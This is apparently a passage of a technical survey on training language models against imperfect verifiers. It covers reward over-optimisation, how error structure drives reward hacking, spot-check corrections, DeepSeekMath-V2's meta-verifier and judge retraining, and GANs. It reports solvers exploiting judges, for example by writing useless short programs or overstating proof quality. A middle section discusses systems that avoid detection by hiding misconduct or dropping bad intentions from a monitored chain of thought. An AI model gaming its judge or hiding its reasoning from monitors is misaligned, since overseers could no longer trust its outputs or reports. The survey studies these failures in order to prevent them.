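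*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of judge errors, covering both programs and learned judges. In one study, researchers flipped the program's rewards on 40% of the questions, which reduced k to 0.2. A solver with 7 billion weights still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH problems, compared with 75.9% under correct rewards. But a Llama model with 8 billion weights collapsed when 30% of the rewards were wrong, even though k was higher, at 0.4.

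Developers who know a judge's error rates can correct the gradient for its errors. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, a program rejected correct answers because of their format. Researchers estimated the program's error rate by sending about 10% of the rejected answers to a small learned judge, and correcting for it raised the solver's result from 20.4 to 31.2. The same correction failed when the wrong labels matched the solver's typical mistakes, even when the researchers supplied the true error rates.

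### Errors the solver can repeat

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) contains the best-known curves of over-optimisation. Gao and his colleagues optimised against a fixed learned judge and used a second learned model, the "gold" reward model, as a stand-in for true quality. As Reddy and Karmakar recount, the judge's score kept rising while the gold score peaked and then fell.

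Reddy and Karmakar obtained the same curve on tasks where correctness could be measured exactly. Each task was to find a short program that turned given inputs into given outputs, so running a candidate showed how many examples it got right. Their learned judge predicted the result without running the program, using only which instructions appeared and which were next to each other. Choosing among 2,048 candidates by running them raised the share of examples solved from 0.079 to 0.831. With the learned judge, the share peaked at around 512 candidates and fell to 0.104 at 2,048.

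The decline did not appear everywhere. In a richer programming language, performance with a similar judge levelled off at about 0.19, and performance with a stronger learned judge was still improving at 4,096 candidates.

They then used a frozen learned judge to train a language model with 1.5 billion weights to write Python, using GRPO and a small KL penalty. The judge was a simple regression on features of the code. Over 400 steps, the judge's score for the solver's programs rose from 0.44 to 0.62. The reward from running the tests, which was not used in this training, rose to 0.62 and then fell to 0.06 as the solver settled on very short, useless programs. An otherwise identical run that used the test results as its reward ended at 0.46. This is one run with a deliberately weak judge, so it shows that a collapse can happen but not how often. DeepSeek's researchers had cited reward hacking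 as one reason for training R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, on rule-based rewards instead of a learned judge.

Over-optimisation can occur even when the solver isn't trying to deceive the judge. Reddy and Karmakar took 32 ordinary attempts at each programming problem and picked the one that a language-model judge overrated most. The judge's scores for these attempts were on average 0.53 above the true results. When they asked a model to write subtly wrong code that would fool the judge, the judge's scores were on average 0.21 too low, partly because most of the code turned out to be correct.

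### The direction of the error

Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) report in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* that a judge that is too generous does more damage than one that is too harsh. Their solver, with 4 billion weights, explained why an access-control policy had allowed or blocked a request, and had to name which of the request's ten features determined the outcome. A program could compute exactly which features mattered by going through all 124,416 possible requests. They trained the solver against seven kinds of degraded judge, six of them programs and one a language model, while the exact program measured the true score, which was 0.731 before this training.

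| Reward used in training | True score afterwards |
|---|---|
| Exact score | 0.838 and 0.905 |
| Exact method, but with one policy rule missing | 0.875 and 0.840 |
| Similar features treated as one | 0.844 and 0.806 |
| Language model identifies the features cited | 0.865 |
| Each feature misread 5% of the time | 0.821 |
| Each feature misread 15% of the time | 0.678 and 0.648 |
| Each feature misread 30% of the time | 0.641 |
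| Checks only the allow-or-block decision | 0.714 |
| Checks only that no important feature is missing | 0.692 |
| Checks only that the cited features settle the decision | 0.667 and 0.639 |

Where the table gives two scores, they come from two runs with different random seeds. The last two judges ignore irrelevant features, so the solver learned to name more of them. On new policies, the last judge gave the first of its two solvers an average score of 0.940, but the true score was 0.667. The judge that checked only the decision failed differently, because it passed nearly every attempt and so left 137 of the 150 training steps with no differences in reward to learn from.

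A judge whose scores are too high or too low may do little harm if it still ranks decisions correctly. When the judge was missing one policy rule, its scores were much too low, but the solver trained with it did as well as those trained on the exact score. The language-model judge scored the worse of two explanations higher only 9% of the time, and its scores were slightly too low on average. This may explain why it did not harm the solver in the single run that used it.

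A judge that randomly misread each of an explanation's ten features 15% of the time made at least one mistake on about 80% of explanations. The solver trained with it finished below its starting score but did not learn to pad its explanations. When the same amount of ranking error reached the solver, the generous judges caused 2.3 times as much damage as the harsh ones.

The direction of this result is more reliable than its size. Arunkumar and colleagues repeated the experiment with the last judge in ten more runs, using different software and two different models. All ten runs showed some damage, which was statistically clear in seven. But the damage ranged from 0.02 to 0.10, compared with about 0.22 in the original experiment, and the researchers could not explain the difference.

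### When many tasks share the same error

Two judges can accept the same number of wrong answers and still have very different effects on the solver. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) trained a tiny network of about 100,000 weights on 64 single-digit multiplications. The judge was a program that accepted the right answer and one wrong answer to each multiplication. The researchers varied how many multiplications shared the same accepted wrong answer, which left the judge's false-positive rate unchanged.

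Before this training, about 13% of the solver's accepted answers were wrong. When the judge accepted each wrong answer on only one multiplication, training reduced that share to 2.5%. When the judge accepted the same wrong answer on all 64 multiplications, the share ended at 16% on average, ranging from 2% to 56% across runs. The difference between the two cases was much larger with GRPO, where accepting the same wrong answer on all 64 raised the share by 66 percentage points.

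This happens because the solver uses the same weights for every task. Suppose the solver tends to answer 24 whatever the question, and the judge wrongly accepts 24 on only one multiplication. The judge penalises 24 on the others, and the resulting changes to the weights make 24 less likely on that one too. If the judge accepts 24 on every multiplication, training on each one reinforces that answer. When Li and colleagues gave each multiplication its own copy of the network, the effect of sharing weights disappeared.

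How a judge's errors are distributed affects which ones developers should fix first. Li and colleagues compared two repairs to the judging program, each of which removed the same number of errors. Removing the one wrong answer that the program accepted for every multiplication left the solver 98.7% accurate, while removing scattered errors left it 90.9% accurate. With a larger training step, the gap was 38 percentage points. A judge that always overrates timetables with too few night staff may therefore be more dangerous than one that makes as many unrelated mistakes, though nobody has yet tested this on a large language model.

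### Why some studies find robustness and others collapse

These distinctions explain much of the disagreement about how accurate a judge has to be. Most studies that find training robust to a poor judge flipped rewards at random, while most that find collapse used judges with a flaw that the solver could find and repeat. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the structure of a judge's errors matters more than their rate.

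A controlled arithmetic experiment in their review shows the difference. The researchers made a program accept wrong answers that contained a particular feature. The solver's accuracy was 0.6% with one such feature and levelled off at 64.3% with another, compared with 85.6% under correct rewards. The solver never exploited a feature that earned the reward only half the time. The damage depended on how often the solver produced the feature before training and how much extra reward the feature brought. In the example, the solver chooses D with probability 0.001 before training, and D brings 0.09 extra reward once the solver nearly always chooses A.

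Some errors recur but offer the solver nothing to exploit. In another study, incomplete software tests raised the training reward by 8.4 points while accuracy on properly tested problems barely changed. Li and colleagues point out that the gaps in such tests differ from task to task, which may be why the solver did not learn a general trick, but they have not tested this explanation. Wrong reference answers can also do gradual harm. When researchers used the solver's own mistakes as reference answers, the solver lost 1.5 points with 10% wrong labels and 9.8 points when all were wrong.

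Learned judges are especially vulnerable because simple inputs often trigger their false positives. Some short, meaningless texts caused widely used language models to accept an answer in most cases. Judges that write out their reasoning had been more accurate on fixed test sets than judges that only output a score, but in one study simple patterns fooled them up to 78% of the time, while the score-only judges were robust to these patterns. In that study, the solver also learned to exploit a reasoning judge during training but not a score-only one.

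The evidence behind this explanation is narrow. Of the 46 studies in the review that trained a solver, 44 used a model from the Qwen family, and most tasks were mathematical. Several of the main results each come from a single run or a single pairing of solver and judge.

### KL penalties and early stopping

A KL penalty works in the four-decision example if β is between about 0.03 and 0.1. The developers need true values of c to find that range, because the judge's scores keep improving as β falls.

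The KL penalty is weaker still against a judge that only accepts or rejects. At the optimum, training with the penalty multiplies the probability of every accepted answer to a task by the same factor. If 13% of the accepted answers were wrong before training, 13% are wrong afterwards, whatever the value of β. Li and colleagues confirmed that this can reduce accuracy in an experiment where the judge would accept each wrong answer on only one multiplication problem. Ordinary training had raised accuracy to 97.8%, but a strong KL penalty kept the original share of wrong answers, and accuracy reached only 82.1%.

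Early stopping limits the damage in a similar way, by ending training before the solver has changed too much, but it is hard to know when to stop. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, developed a signal for this that needs no second judge. Their solver answered medical and science questions, and the judge marked each answer against a rubric, a list of criteria written for that question. At intervals, they showed the solver the rubric, sampled its answers, and measured how much less likely it was to give the same answers without seeing the rubric. This difference should shrink as the solver learns to meet the criteria without being shown them.

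In all four main runs, the signal had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.97 with the marks of a panel of three stronger models, and it peaked within 100 training steps of when those marks peaked. The training judge's score was still at or near its highest at the end of every run, so it gave no sign that training should stop. With the weaker of two judges, quality on an independent medical benchmark peaked at step 200, and by step 450 the solver had lost a quarter of its gain. Stopping at the peak would have prevented that loss, but would not have removed the errors the solver had already learned.

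### Stronger judges and several judges

Both judges in that study were language models. Before training, the weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the panel on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. The strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed on 92% of both. At regular intervals, Mahmoud and colleagues calculated the share of criteria newly credited to the solver that all three panel members rejected.

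| Training judge | Wrong new credit, medicine | Wrong new credit, science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| Strong | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

A difference of 9 to 16 percentage points in test accuracy therefore led to a much larger difference in what the solver learned. Wrong credit from the weak judge grew in the same way for solvers with 14 and 32 billion weights. The panel can be wrong, but its members agreed with human experts about as well as experts agree with one another.

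Even so, the strong judge didn't make the answers better overall. On the medical questions, panel members who used the rubric preferred the trained solver's answers 86% of the time. Without it, they preferred the original model's answers 78% of the time. The trained solver's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much longer. About 90% of the marks in the rubrics were for including something, and few penalised errors or irrelevant material. A more accurate judge applies such a rubric more faithfully, so fixing this problem requires a better rubric.

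Developers can also train the judge on known weaknesses before using it. In one study in Gupta and Joshi's review, this reduced the average number of false positives during training from 655 to 42 and prevented all eight collapses that had occurred without it. But a new search found other inputs that the improved judges accepted 9% to 31% of the time.

Adjusting the judge's scores to be right on average does not help best-of-N selection if their order stays the same. When Reddy and Karmakar adjusted the scores of a judge that was too harsh overall, its average error fell by 30%, but its worst overestimates grew because the adjustment raised most scores.

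Using several judges helps if they make different mistakes. If three judges each accept 10% of wrong decisions, all three will accept the same wrong decision only 0.1% of the time when their errors are independent, but 10% of the time when their errors are identical. Language models tend to share mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading models carried about as much information as two independent judges. In that study, more sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap to independent voting. They did better in another study, but neither study trained a solver on the combined verdicts.

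### Spot checks against the truth

All these remedies leave the developers dependent on the judge, or on other models that may share its errors. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove that this dependence can make the solver less accurate. They assume a fixed judge that accepts every correct decision and some wrong ones. Let p be the share of decisions the judge accepts, and q the share of accepted decisions that are wrong. The share of correct decisions is p(1 − q). If training raises p from 0.5 to 0.8 while q rises from 0.2 to 0.6, the reward rises but the share of correct decisions falls from 0.40 to 0.32.

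As errors that the judge accepts make up a larger share of all accepted decisions, they contribute more to the next update, which can make them more common still. Updates that make correct decisions more likely can also make these errors more likely if the same weights produce both.

The developers cannot detect this exploitation from the training record alone. Two wards could use the same judge and have identical tasks, decisions, scores and gradients, even if every accepted timetable is valid on one ward and some are invalid on the other. No method that uses only this record can distinguish the wards. By the same argument, Moya and colleagues show that no adjustment based on the record alone, including a KL penalty, can guarantee fewer accepted errors without losing correct decisions.

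Checking some accepted decisions against the truth breaks the tie, and needs fewer checks than one might expect. If 5% of the accepted timetables are invalid, a manager who checks 60 at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one. The developers can then stop the run, or use the errors to correct it. Moya and colleagues propose the following correction, which leaves the judge frozen:

1. Check a sample of accepted decisions for true correctness.
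2. Compute the change in the solver's weights that would make the errors found less likely.
3. Remove the part of that change that would alter the overall acceptance rate.
4. Add the rest to the ordinary update.

If the acceptance rate is unaffected and accepted errors become less likely, correct decisions must become more likely.

One test of the correction used a language model with half a billion weights, which had to replace a series of digits according to given rules. The judge was a program that checked only the last two digits. With ordinary GRPO, the judge accepted 99.4% of the solver's answers, but only 2.2% were correct. With the correction, 97.2% were correct when every accepted answer was checked, and 95.2% when a quarter of them were. The problem was unusually easy to provoke in this test because the starting model had already learned the error and each prompt contained a wrong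 answer that would pass. Checking a quarter of accepted answers would also be far too much work for a ward manager, though it might be practical for a slow program.

Fewer checks may be enough if the developers also use them to update the judge. In Reddy and Karmakar's Python experiment, refitting the judge on test results for 10% of recent programs left the true reward at 0.40 instead of 0.06. The average disagreement between the judge and the tests did not track how badly the solver was exploiting the judge, though they had hoped to use it as an alarm. Developers can also replace the judge's reward with the true reward on some training steps. In the arithmetic experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, doing so every ten steps meant that progress was delayed instead of reaching a plateau, but preventing a collapse took a true reward every second step.

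### Misconduct that the judge does not detect

Spot checks work only if someone can establish the truth about a decision. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues that this condition fails for an AI system that can hide what it does. A judge can penalise misconduct such as lying only when it detects it, so a solver can avoid the penalty either by becoming honest or by becoming harder to catch. This resembles Moya and colleagues' result, with undetected lies in place of accepted errors.

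One objection is that learned classifiers, such as spam filters, often work well even when people try to fool them. Byrnes answers that developers improved those classifiers by observing failures and fixing them. They cannot do this with a system that behaves well until it has an opportunity to do serious harm, because there is no failure to observe beforehand. He shows that the signal cannot distinguish the two outcomes, but not which one training is more likely to produce.

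The same concern affects whether developers let the judge read the chain of thought, the reasoning that many solvers write before their answer. If the judge penalises bad intentions in that text, the solver may stop writing them down without changing what it does. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) notes that an unpenalised chain of thought may still contain information that training discourages in the answer, such as an intention to misbehave. A separate monitor can then look for that information.

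OpenAI stated in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) that it does not show its automated graders the chain of thought. But it has also disclosed that graders accidentally scored chains of thought during some of the training of recent models. OpenAI presented evidence that this had not made the models' reasoning less useful for monitoring. The reviewer in Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis.

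## Retraining the judge as the solver improves

A frozen judge was trained on decisions from one version of the solver but has to score decisions from later versions, which may be unlike anything in its training data. The later versions' errors are also harder to find, because training has already removed many of the errors the judge catches.

Suppose 90% of the untrained solver's invalid timetables contain a double booking and the other 10% break a rest rule that spans two weeks. The judge rejects 95% of the double bookings but only 20% of the rest-rule errors, so it catches 87.5% of invalid timetables. Training then eliminates most double bookings, until they make up only 10% of the remaining errors. The same judge now catches only 27.5% of invalid timetables, although its weights have not changed.

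Chen and Pan (2026), in *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators*, measured such a decline in image generation. Their judge was a frozen copy of the part of the model that interprets images, and it scored how well each image matched its prompt. For comparison, they averaged the scores of three independently developed image judges. The rank correlation between the frozen judge's scores and this average fell from 0.76 to 0.18 as training moved the solver away from its starting point.

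The solver's images followed the prompts less well, but they remained varied and looked normal, so a check for strange outputs would have missed the problem. For example, a cat that should have faced a window faced the viewer, and a white truck became a van. The solver lost 7.6 points on GenEval, a benchmark for following prompts.

Chen and Pan also tried updating the judge on the solver's latest images, using the judge's own scores as labels, in five rounds of 2,000 training steps each. The correlation recovered briefly each time, but its peak fell from 0.50 to 0.19 over the five rounds. The updates added new images but no new information about which ones were good. Useful retraining therefore needs labels more accurate than the judge's own scores.

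### A judge for mathematical proofs

Such labels are hard to obtain for mathematical proofs because many proof problems have no final answer to check. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, November 2025) gives an unusually complete account of how the Chinese AI company DeepSeek trained a language model to write proofs in ordinary language, using a learned judge that the company retrained as the solver improved.

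They collected 17,503 problems from Art of Problem Solving, a website for competition mathematics. An earlier DeepSeek model wrote the first proofs. It tended to write short proofs with many errors, so they prompted it to revise each one several times. Mathematical experts then scored a random sample:

- 1 for a complete and rigorous proof
- 0.5 for a proof with sound overall logic but minor errors or missing details
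- 0 for a proof with a fatal error or a critical gap

The judge, or verifier, receives a problem and a proof but no reference solution. It writes an analysis that lists any faults, then gives a score s′. Its reward in reinforcement learning is 1 − |s′ − s|, where s is the experts' score, provided that its response follows the required format. A judge that gives 0.5 to a perfect proof therefore still earns half the reward.

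This reward encourages a middle score when the evidence is evenly balanced. If the judge gives 0 and 1 a 40% chance each and 0.5 a 20% chance, a score of 0.5 earns 0.6 on average, while a score of 0 or 1 earns 0.5. But when the judge is choosing only between 0 and 1, this reward, like Heimdall's reward of +1 or −1, doesn't encourage it to report how confident it is.

### Checking the judge's reasons

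A judge can also earn the full reward with a wrong analysis if its score matches the experts' score. Suppose the experts gave 0.5 to a proof that omits a case in step 3. A judge that gives 0.5 because of an invented fault in step 7 still earns the full reward. This is a problem because later stages of training use the judge's analyses as well as its scores.

Judges often reject invalid proofs for the wrong reason. In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked 11 language models to judge 888 proofs that experts had annotated in detail. The models' success rate at rejecting invalid proofs was 12.3 percentage points lower on average when a rejection counted only if its explanation agreed with the experts' analysis. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the rate fell from 70.6% to 55.8%.

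DeepSeek closed the loophole with a meta-verifier, a second judge that assesses the first judge's analyses. Experts scored a set of analyses as 0, 0.5 or 1, according to whether the faults existed and justified the score. Shao and colleagues trained the meta-verifier to predict these scores, and then continued training the judge with the reward

(1 − |s′ − s|) × (meta-verifier's score for the analysis)

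The judge that invented a fault now gets no reward if the meta-verifier gives its analysis a 0. On held-out proofs, the average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of the judge's scores stayed the same. The meta-verifier that supplied the reward also produced these quality figures, so the judge may partly have learned to exploit the meta-verifier's errors.

Kong and colleagues ran a more independent test of rewarding a judge's explanations. They trained one judge only on its verdicts and another on both its verdicts and its explanations. On 94 held-out proofs, the second judge rejected 72.1% of the invalid ones and had an F1 of 69.0, compared with 67.3% and 66.4 for the first. The difference in rejections is fewer than five proofs, so this is weak evidence of a benefit. Their meta-verifier's task was also easier than that of DeepSeek's, because it could compare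 each explanation with an expert's.

### Rewarding the solver for assessing itself

DeepSeek's solver, the proof generator, could have used the judge's score alone as its reward. But when Shao and colleagues asked the solver to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to claim that the proof was correct even when the judge could easily find flaws. They therefore made the self-assessment part of the reward:

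R = 0.76 s + 0.24 (1 − |s′ − s|) q

Here s is the judge's score for the proof, s′ is the score that the solver gives itself, and q is the quality of the written self-assessment, scored in the same way as the judge's analyses. A response in the wrong format earns nothing. With a perfect self-assessment score (q = 1), the rewards are as follows:

| Judge's score for the proof | Solver's own score | Reward |
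|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

A solver that overstates the quality of its proof would probably also get a lower q, so the real penalty for false confidence is larger than the table shows. Admitting a minor flaw raises the reward from 0.50 to at most 0.62, while fixing it raises the reward to 1. The solver can revise its proof before giving its final response, so it gets the highest reward by finding and fixing flaws before then.

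The self-assessment reward measures agreement with the judge, so it encourages honesty only where the judge is right. If the judge misses a flaw and gives the proof a 1, a solver that reports the flaw and gives itself 0.5 receives at most 0.88, while one that reports a perfect proof can receive 1.

### How a new proof gets its label

As the solver improved, its errors became subtler and the experts needed more time to find them. Shao and colleagues first helped the experts by running the judge several times on each proof and showing them the faults it reported. They then automated the rest of the labelling:

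1. The judge writes n independent analyses of the proof.
2. The meta-verifier checks each analysis that reports a fault m times. An analysis counts as valid if most of its checks confirm it.
3. If at least k of the analyses with the lowest score are valid, the proof gets that score as its label.
4. If no reported fault survives the checks, the proof gets the label 1.
5. In any other case, the developers discard the proof or send it to an expert.

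Here is an invented example with n = 8, m = 5 and k = 2:

| Number of analyses | Score | Reported fault | Checks that confirm it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | None | No checks needed |
| 1 | 0.5 | Unclear notation in step 2 | 1 of 5 |
| 1 | 0.5 | Missing detail in step 6 | 3 of 5 |
| 1 | 0 | Possible division by zero in step 4 | 5 of 5 |
| 1 | 0 | Possible division by zero in step 4 | 4 of 5 |

The lowest score is 0, and both analyses that gave it are valid, so the proof gets the label 0, even though the eight scores average 0.625 and half of the analyses found nothing wrong. If the checks had confirmed only one of the two zeros, the proof would have gone to an expert or been thrown away. If they had confirmed none of the four reported faults, the label would have been 1.

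Running the judge repeatedly helps because a judge that usually misses a fault may still find it occasionally. If each analysis independently has a 10% chance of finding the fault, the chance that at least one finds it is 57% with 8 analyses and 99.9% with 64. But if each analysis of a sound proof also has a 5% chance of reporting a nonexistent fault, 64 analyses will produce at least one false alarm 96% of the time. The meta-verifier has to remove these false alarms, which should be easier than finding faults because each check concerns a specific claim.

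The label 1 is the least reliable, because it means only that nobody found a fault. Repeated analyses, like the majority votes that Rahman and colleagues used, cannot correct a mistake that the judge makes every time. If the judge never notices an error in a proof, the proof gets the label 1, and retraining then teaches the judge to accept that error.

Shao and colleagues report that automatic labels completely replaced human ones in the last two rounds of training. They also report that spot checks agreed well with expert judgment, but they give no figure. In each round they trained the judge first, then trained the solver starting from the judge's weights. The next round's judge started from a model that could both judge and solve.

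### Results and who graded them

The system's most impressive results are on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and the China Mathematical Olympiad (CMO), which are for school students, and the Putnam competition, which is for North American undergraduates.

| Test | Method | Grader | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 91 problems at the level of a Chinese school league | Single attempts | DeepSeek's own judge | Ahead of GPT-5 Thinking High and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all five subject areas |
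| IMO 2025 | Heavy search | Mathematical experts | 5 of 6 problems solved |
| CMO 2024 | Heavy search | Mathematical experts | 4 of 6 solved, with partial credit on another |
| Putnam 2024 | Heavy search | Mathematical experts | 118 of 120 points |

The highest human score on that Putnam was 90. For the single attempts, each model wrote 8 proofs per problem, and a majority vote over 8 of the judge's analyses decided whether each proof was correct. This comparison favours DeepSeek's solver because, unlike the other two models, it had been trained to satisfy this judge or its earlier versions.

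Expert grading avoids that problem, but the experts graded only the best proofs from a large search, in which the final solver both wrote and checked the proofs. For each problem, the search began with 64 proofs and 64 analyses of each, or 4,096 analyses in total. Each round kept the 64 proofs with the highest average scores and paired each with 8 of its analyses, and the solver wrote a revised proof for every pair. This was repeated up to 16 times, or until one proof passed all 64 checks.

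This kind of search can improve results considerably without further training. In *QED-Nano*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) tried DeepSeek's search method on a much smaller solver, with 4 billion weights. Its score on IMO-ProofBench, a set of olympiad-style proof problems, rose from 40% to 54%, but the solver used 17 times as many tokens.

The competition results show that the whole system can write correct proofs for very hard problems, but they don't show how much training against the judge contributed, because the starting model was already strong and the system also judged proofs during the search. Shao and colleagues did not train a comparison solver against a frozen first-round judge, so the benefit of retraining the judge is unknown. They also did not compare solvers trained with and without the meta-verifier.

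### Later systems

Qu and colleagues describe DeepSeek's training as expensive and hard to reproduce, because DeepSeek did not release the training data or reward functions and relied on human judgment at several stages. When they tested the finished model on IMO-ProofBench, it averaged 57.9%, slightly below the 58.7% of Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which also graded the answers.

The solver QED-Nano learned from a judge that was not retrained. It was first fine-tuned on 7,500 proofs written by DeepSeekMath-V2. It then trained by reinforcement learning, with an existing language model, GPT-OSS-20B, marking each proof against a rubric that Gemini 3 Pro had written for that problem. The reinforcement learning raised the solver's score from 33.3% to 44.9% on one set of proof problems, but only from 39.5% to 40.0% on IMO-ProofBench. An experienced evaluator reviewed a sample of the proofs and found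 no clear sign that they exploited the Gemini grader.

Developers can therefore make some progress with a fixed judge, at least when it has a detailed rubric for every problem. But QED-Nano is not a clean test of whether retraining is necessary, because its solver had already copied proofs from a system with a retrained judge.

*An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes NVIDIA's system, which is closer to DeepSeek's. NVIDIA largely kept DeepSeek's reward for the solver but removed the part for self-assessment, lowering its weight from 0.24 to 0 and raising the weight on the rest from 0.76 to 1. During training, the solver's results on 133 proof problems improved along with its reward. GPT-5.5 graded those results but did not supply the reward, so the improvement is better evidence than DeepSeek's single-attempt comparison that training on a judge's score improves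 proofs.

Official graders gave the NVIDIA system 30 of 42 points at the 2026 IMO, one above the gold-medal threshold. The system used three versions of the same model and a heavy search. It got full marks on four problems and one point on each of the other two. Its own judges estimated a total of about 32 points, and so did a separate jury of models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Both overestimates came from the two problems the system failed to solve. Moshkov and colleagues attribute this to "a shared blind spot in model-based verification".

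Such a blind spot would also affect DeepSeek's automatic labels. In a separate test, Moshkov and colleagues found a proof that three versions of their model gave full marks in all 24 judgments, although a counterexample shows that its answer is wrong. If DeepSeek's judge missed the error as consistently, DeepSeek's labelling rule would give this proof a 1.

Requiring every judgment to be favourable also makes the system reject more correct proofs. Moshkov and colleagues tested this rule on 300 proofs, treating the jury's scores as correct. When all 16 judgments had to be favourable, the system accepted 1.1% of the incorrect proofs but rejected 81.3% of the correct ones. Requiring only 14 favourable judgments reduced wrongful rejections to 59.4% but raised wrongful acceptances to 17.0%. The increase in wrongful rejections was much smaller for Kong and colleagues' judge. Requiring all eight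 of its verdicts to agree raised the share of invalid proofs it rejected from 77.0% to 85.0%, while the share of valid proofs it accepted fell only from 81.4% to 79.4%. Many proofs in Moshkov and colleagues' test were difficult cases that had nearly passed, which may explain part of the difference.

### How often to retrain

Nobody seems to have measured how often a judge of proofs needs retraining. The closest evidence comes from chat models. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, simulated four rounds of retraining, using a reward model with 7 billion weights in place of human raters. In each round, this model compared answers that the latest solver gave to 1,000 instructions. Wolf and colleagues trained a new, much smaller judge on these comparisons, then trained the solver against it for 6,000 steps.

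Over-optimisation tended to decrease from round to round, but some remained after the fourth. For most methods, the gains in quality became small after three rounds. Judges trained on the comparisons from every round led to far better solvers than judges trained only on the newest comparisons or on a fixed-size sample. A likely reason is that a judge trained only on recent comparisons can stop recognising old errors, which the solver may then repeat.

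Wolf and colleagues found that restarting the solver from its original weights in each round was the safest choice, because a solver that kept its weights often failed to recover from early over-optimisation. DeepSeek carried weights over between rounds, so its solver might have kept flaws it learned from an early judge. But Wolf and colleagues' solver had only 410 million weights, and their results may not apply to a model as large as DeepSeek's.

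Developers can also retrain the judge when it shows signs of being out of date, rather than on a fixed schedule. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of judges for robot control, warns that a one-time correction to a judge stops working after the next round of training. It recommends scoring the solver's decisions with both the training judge and a panel of judges that the solver has never trained against. A widening gap between the two scores would suggest that the training judge needs new data.

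Chen and Pan used a similar signal to decide when to consult their outside judges. They saved a copy of the judge early in training and compared its scores with those of a version that kept changing. When the two sets of scores differed by an unusually large amount, Chen and Pan sent a few of the images to the outside judges and used the outside scores to correct the reward. The outside judges scored only one image in 16, yet the solver did better on two benchmarks than one trained with outside scores for every image.

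A retrained judge can also be worse than the one it replaces, so *Verifier-Harness Co-Evolution for Training-Free Self-Improvement on Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) tests each new judge before adopting it. The method rewrites the judge's criteria at scheduled points and leaves its weights alone. The new judge replaces the current one only if it improves on the type of comparison where it is weakest, wins more held-out comparisons against the current judge than it loses, and does not become much worse on any type of comparison. Developers could apply the same test to a retrained network.

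## Training judge and solver as opponents

When developers retrain a judge in rounds, the solver can exploit the judge's mistakes until the next round. They can shorten the time between judge updates by updating the two networks in turn, every step or every few steps. The judge learns to detect the current solver's bad solutions, and the solver learns to write solutions that the current judge accepts. DeepSeekMath-V2 is less adversarial because its solver earns part of its reward by agreeing with the judge about flaws in the solver's own proofs.

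A judge could catch every bad decision by rejecting everything, and a solver could beat a poor judge with wrong decisions, so training them against each other is not enough. Each scheme also needs an anchor, a source of information outside the two networks that determines what the judge should accept.

### Generative adversarial networks

The best-known contest of this kind is the generative adversarial network (GAN), which Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues introduced in *Generative Adversarial Nets* (2014). Its anchor is a set of reference examples, such as photographs. The solver, or generator, turns random numbers into an image. The judge, or discriminator, receives references and the solver's images in equal numbers and estimates the probability that each one is a reference. There is no separate task x, so the score is simply J(y). Both networks train on the same quantity:

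V = E_ref[log J(y)] + E_solver[log(1 − J(y))]

The first average is over the references and the second is over the solver's images. The judge's updates raise V and the solver's updates lower it, which makes this a minimax game. For the judge, raising V is the same as lowering the usual cross-entropy, with label 1 for references and label 0 for the solver's images.

Let p(y) be the probability of an image among the references and π(y) its probability under the solver. That image contributes p log J + π log(1 − J) to V. Setting the derivative p/J − π/(1 − J) to zero gives the best possible judge:

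J*(y) = p(y) / (p(y) + π(y))

With this judge, V equals −log 4 plus twice the Jensen-Shannon divergence between p and π. That divergence is the average KL divergence of the two distributions from their midpoint, and is zero only when they are identical. The ideal solver therefore reproduces the reference distribution exactly, and the ideal judge then gives every image a score of ½.

Goodfellow and colleagues proved that training reaches this point if the judge is optimal at every step and training can adjust each image's probability directly. In practice, training adjusts the solver's weights instead, so the proof does not cover it. In their experiments, they alternated one judge update with one solver update.

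### The solver's gradient early in training

A new solver produces images that look nothing like photographs, so the judge soon rejects them with confidence. A solver that minimises log(1 − J) learns little from these rejections, because the gradient with respect to the judge's raw output z is −J, which is close to zero for a rejected image. Goodfellow and colleagues switched the solver's loss to −log J, which has the same equilibrium but a gradient of −(1 − J), which is largest in magnitude when the judge confidently rejects an image.

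The switch also changes which images most influence the solver. Suppose the references are half dogs and half cats, while the solver makes 90% dogs and 10% cats. The best judge gives dogs 0.5/1.4 = 0.36 and cats 0.5/0.6 = 0.83. Under the original loss, each cat has more than twice the influence of each dog. Under −log J, each dog has almost four times the influence of each cat. Eide, Solberg and Kåsen (2020) argue in *Sample weighting as an explanation for mode collapse in generative adversarial networks* that this reversal makes the solver prone to stop making the kinds of image it already makes too rarely. They tested a loss that keeps the original weighting without the vanishing gradient. On two standard sets of small images, the solver trained with this loss covered more of the variety in the references, and training was more stable.

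### Mode collapse

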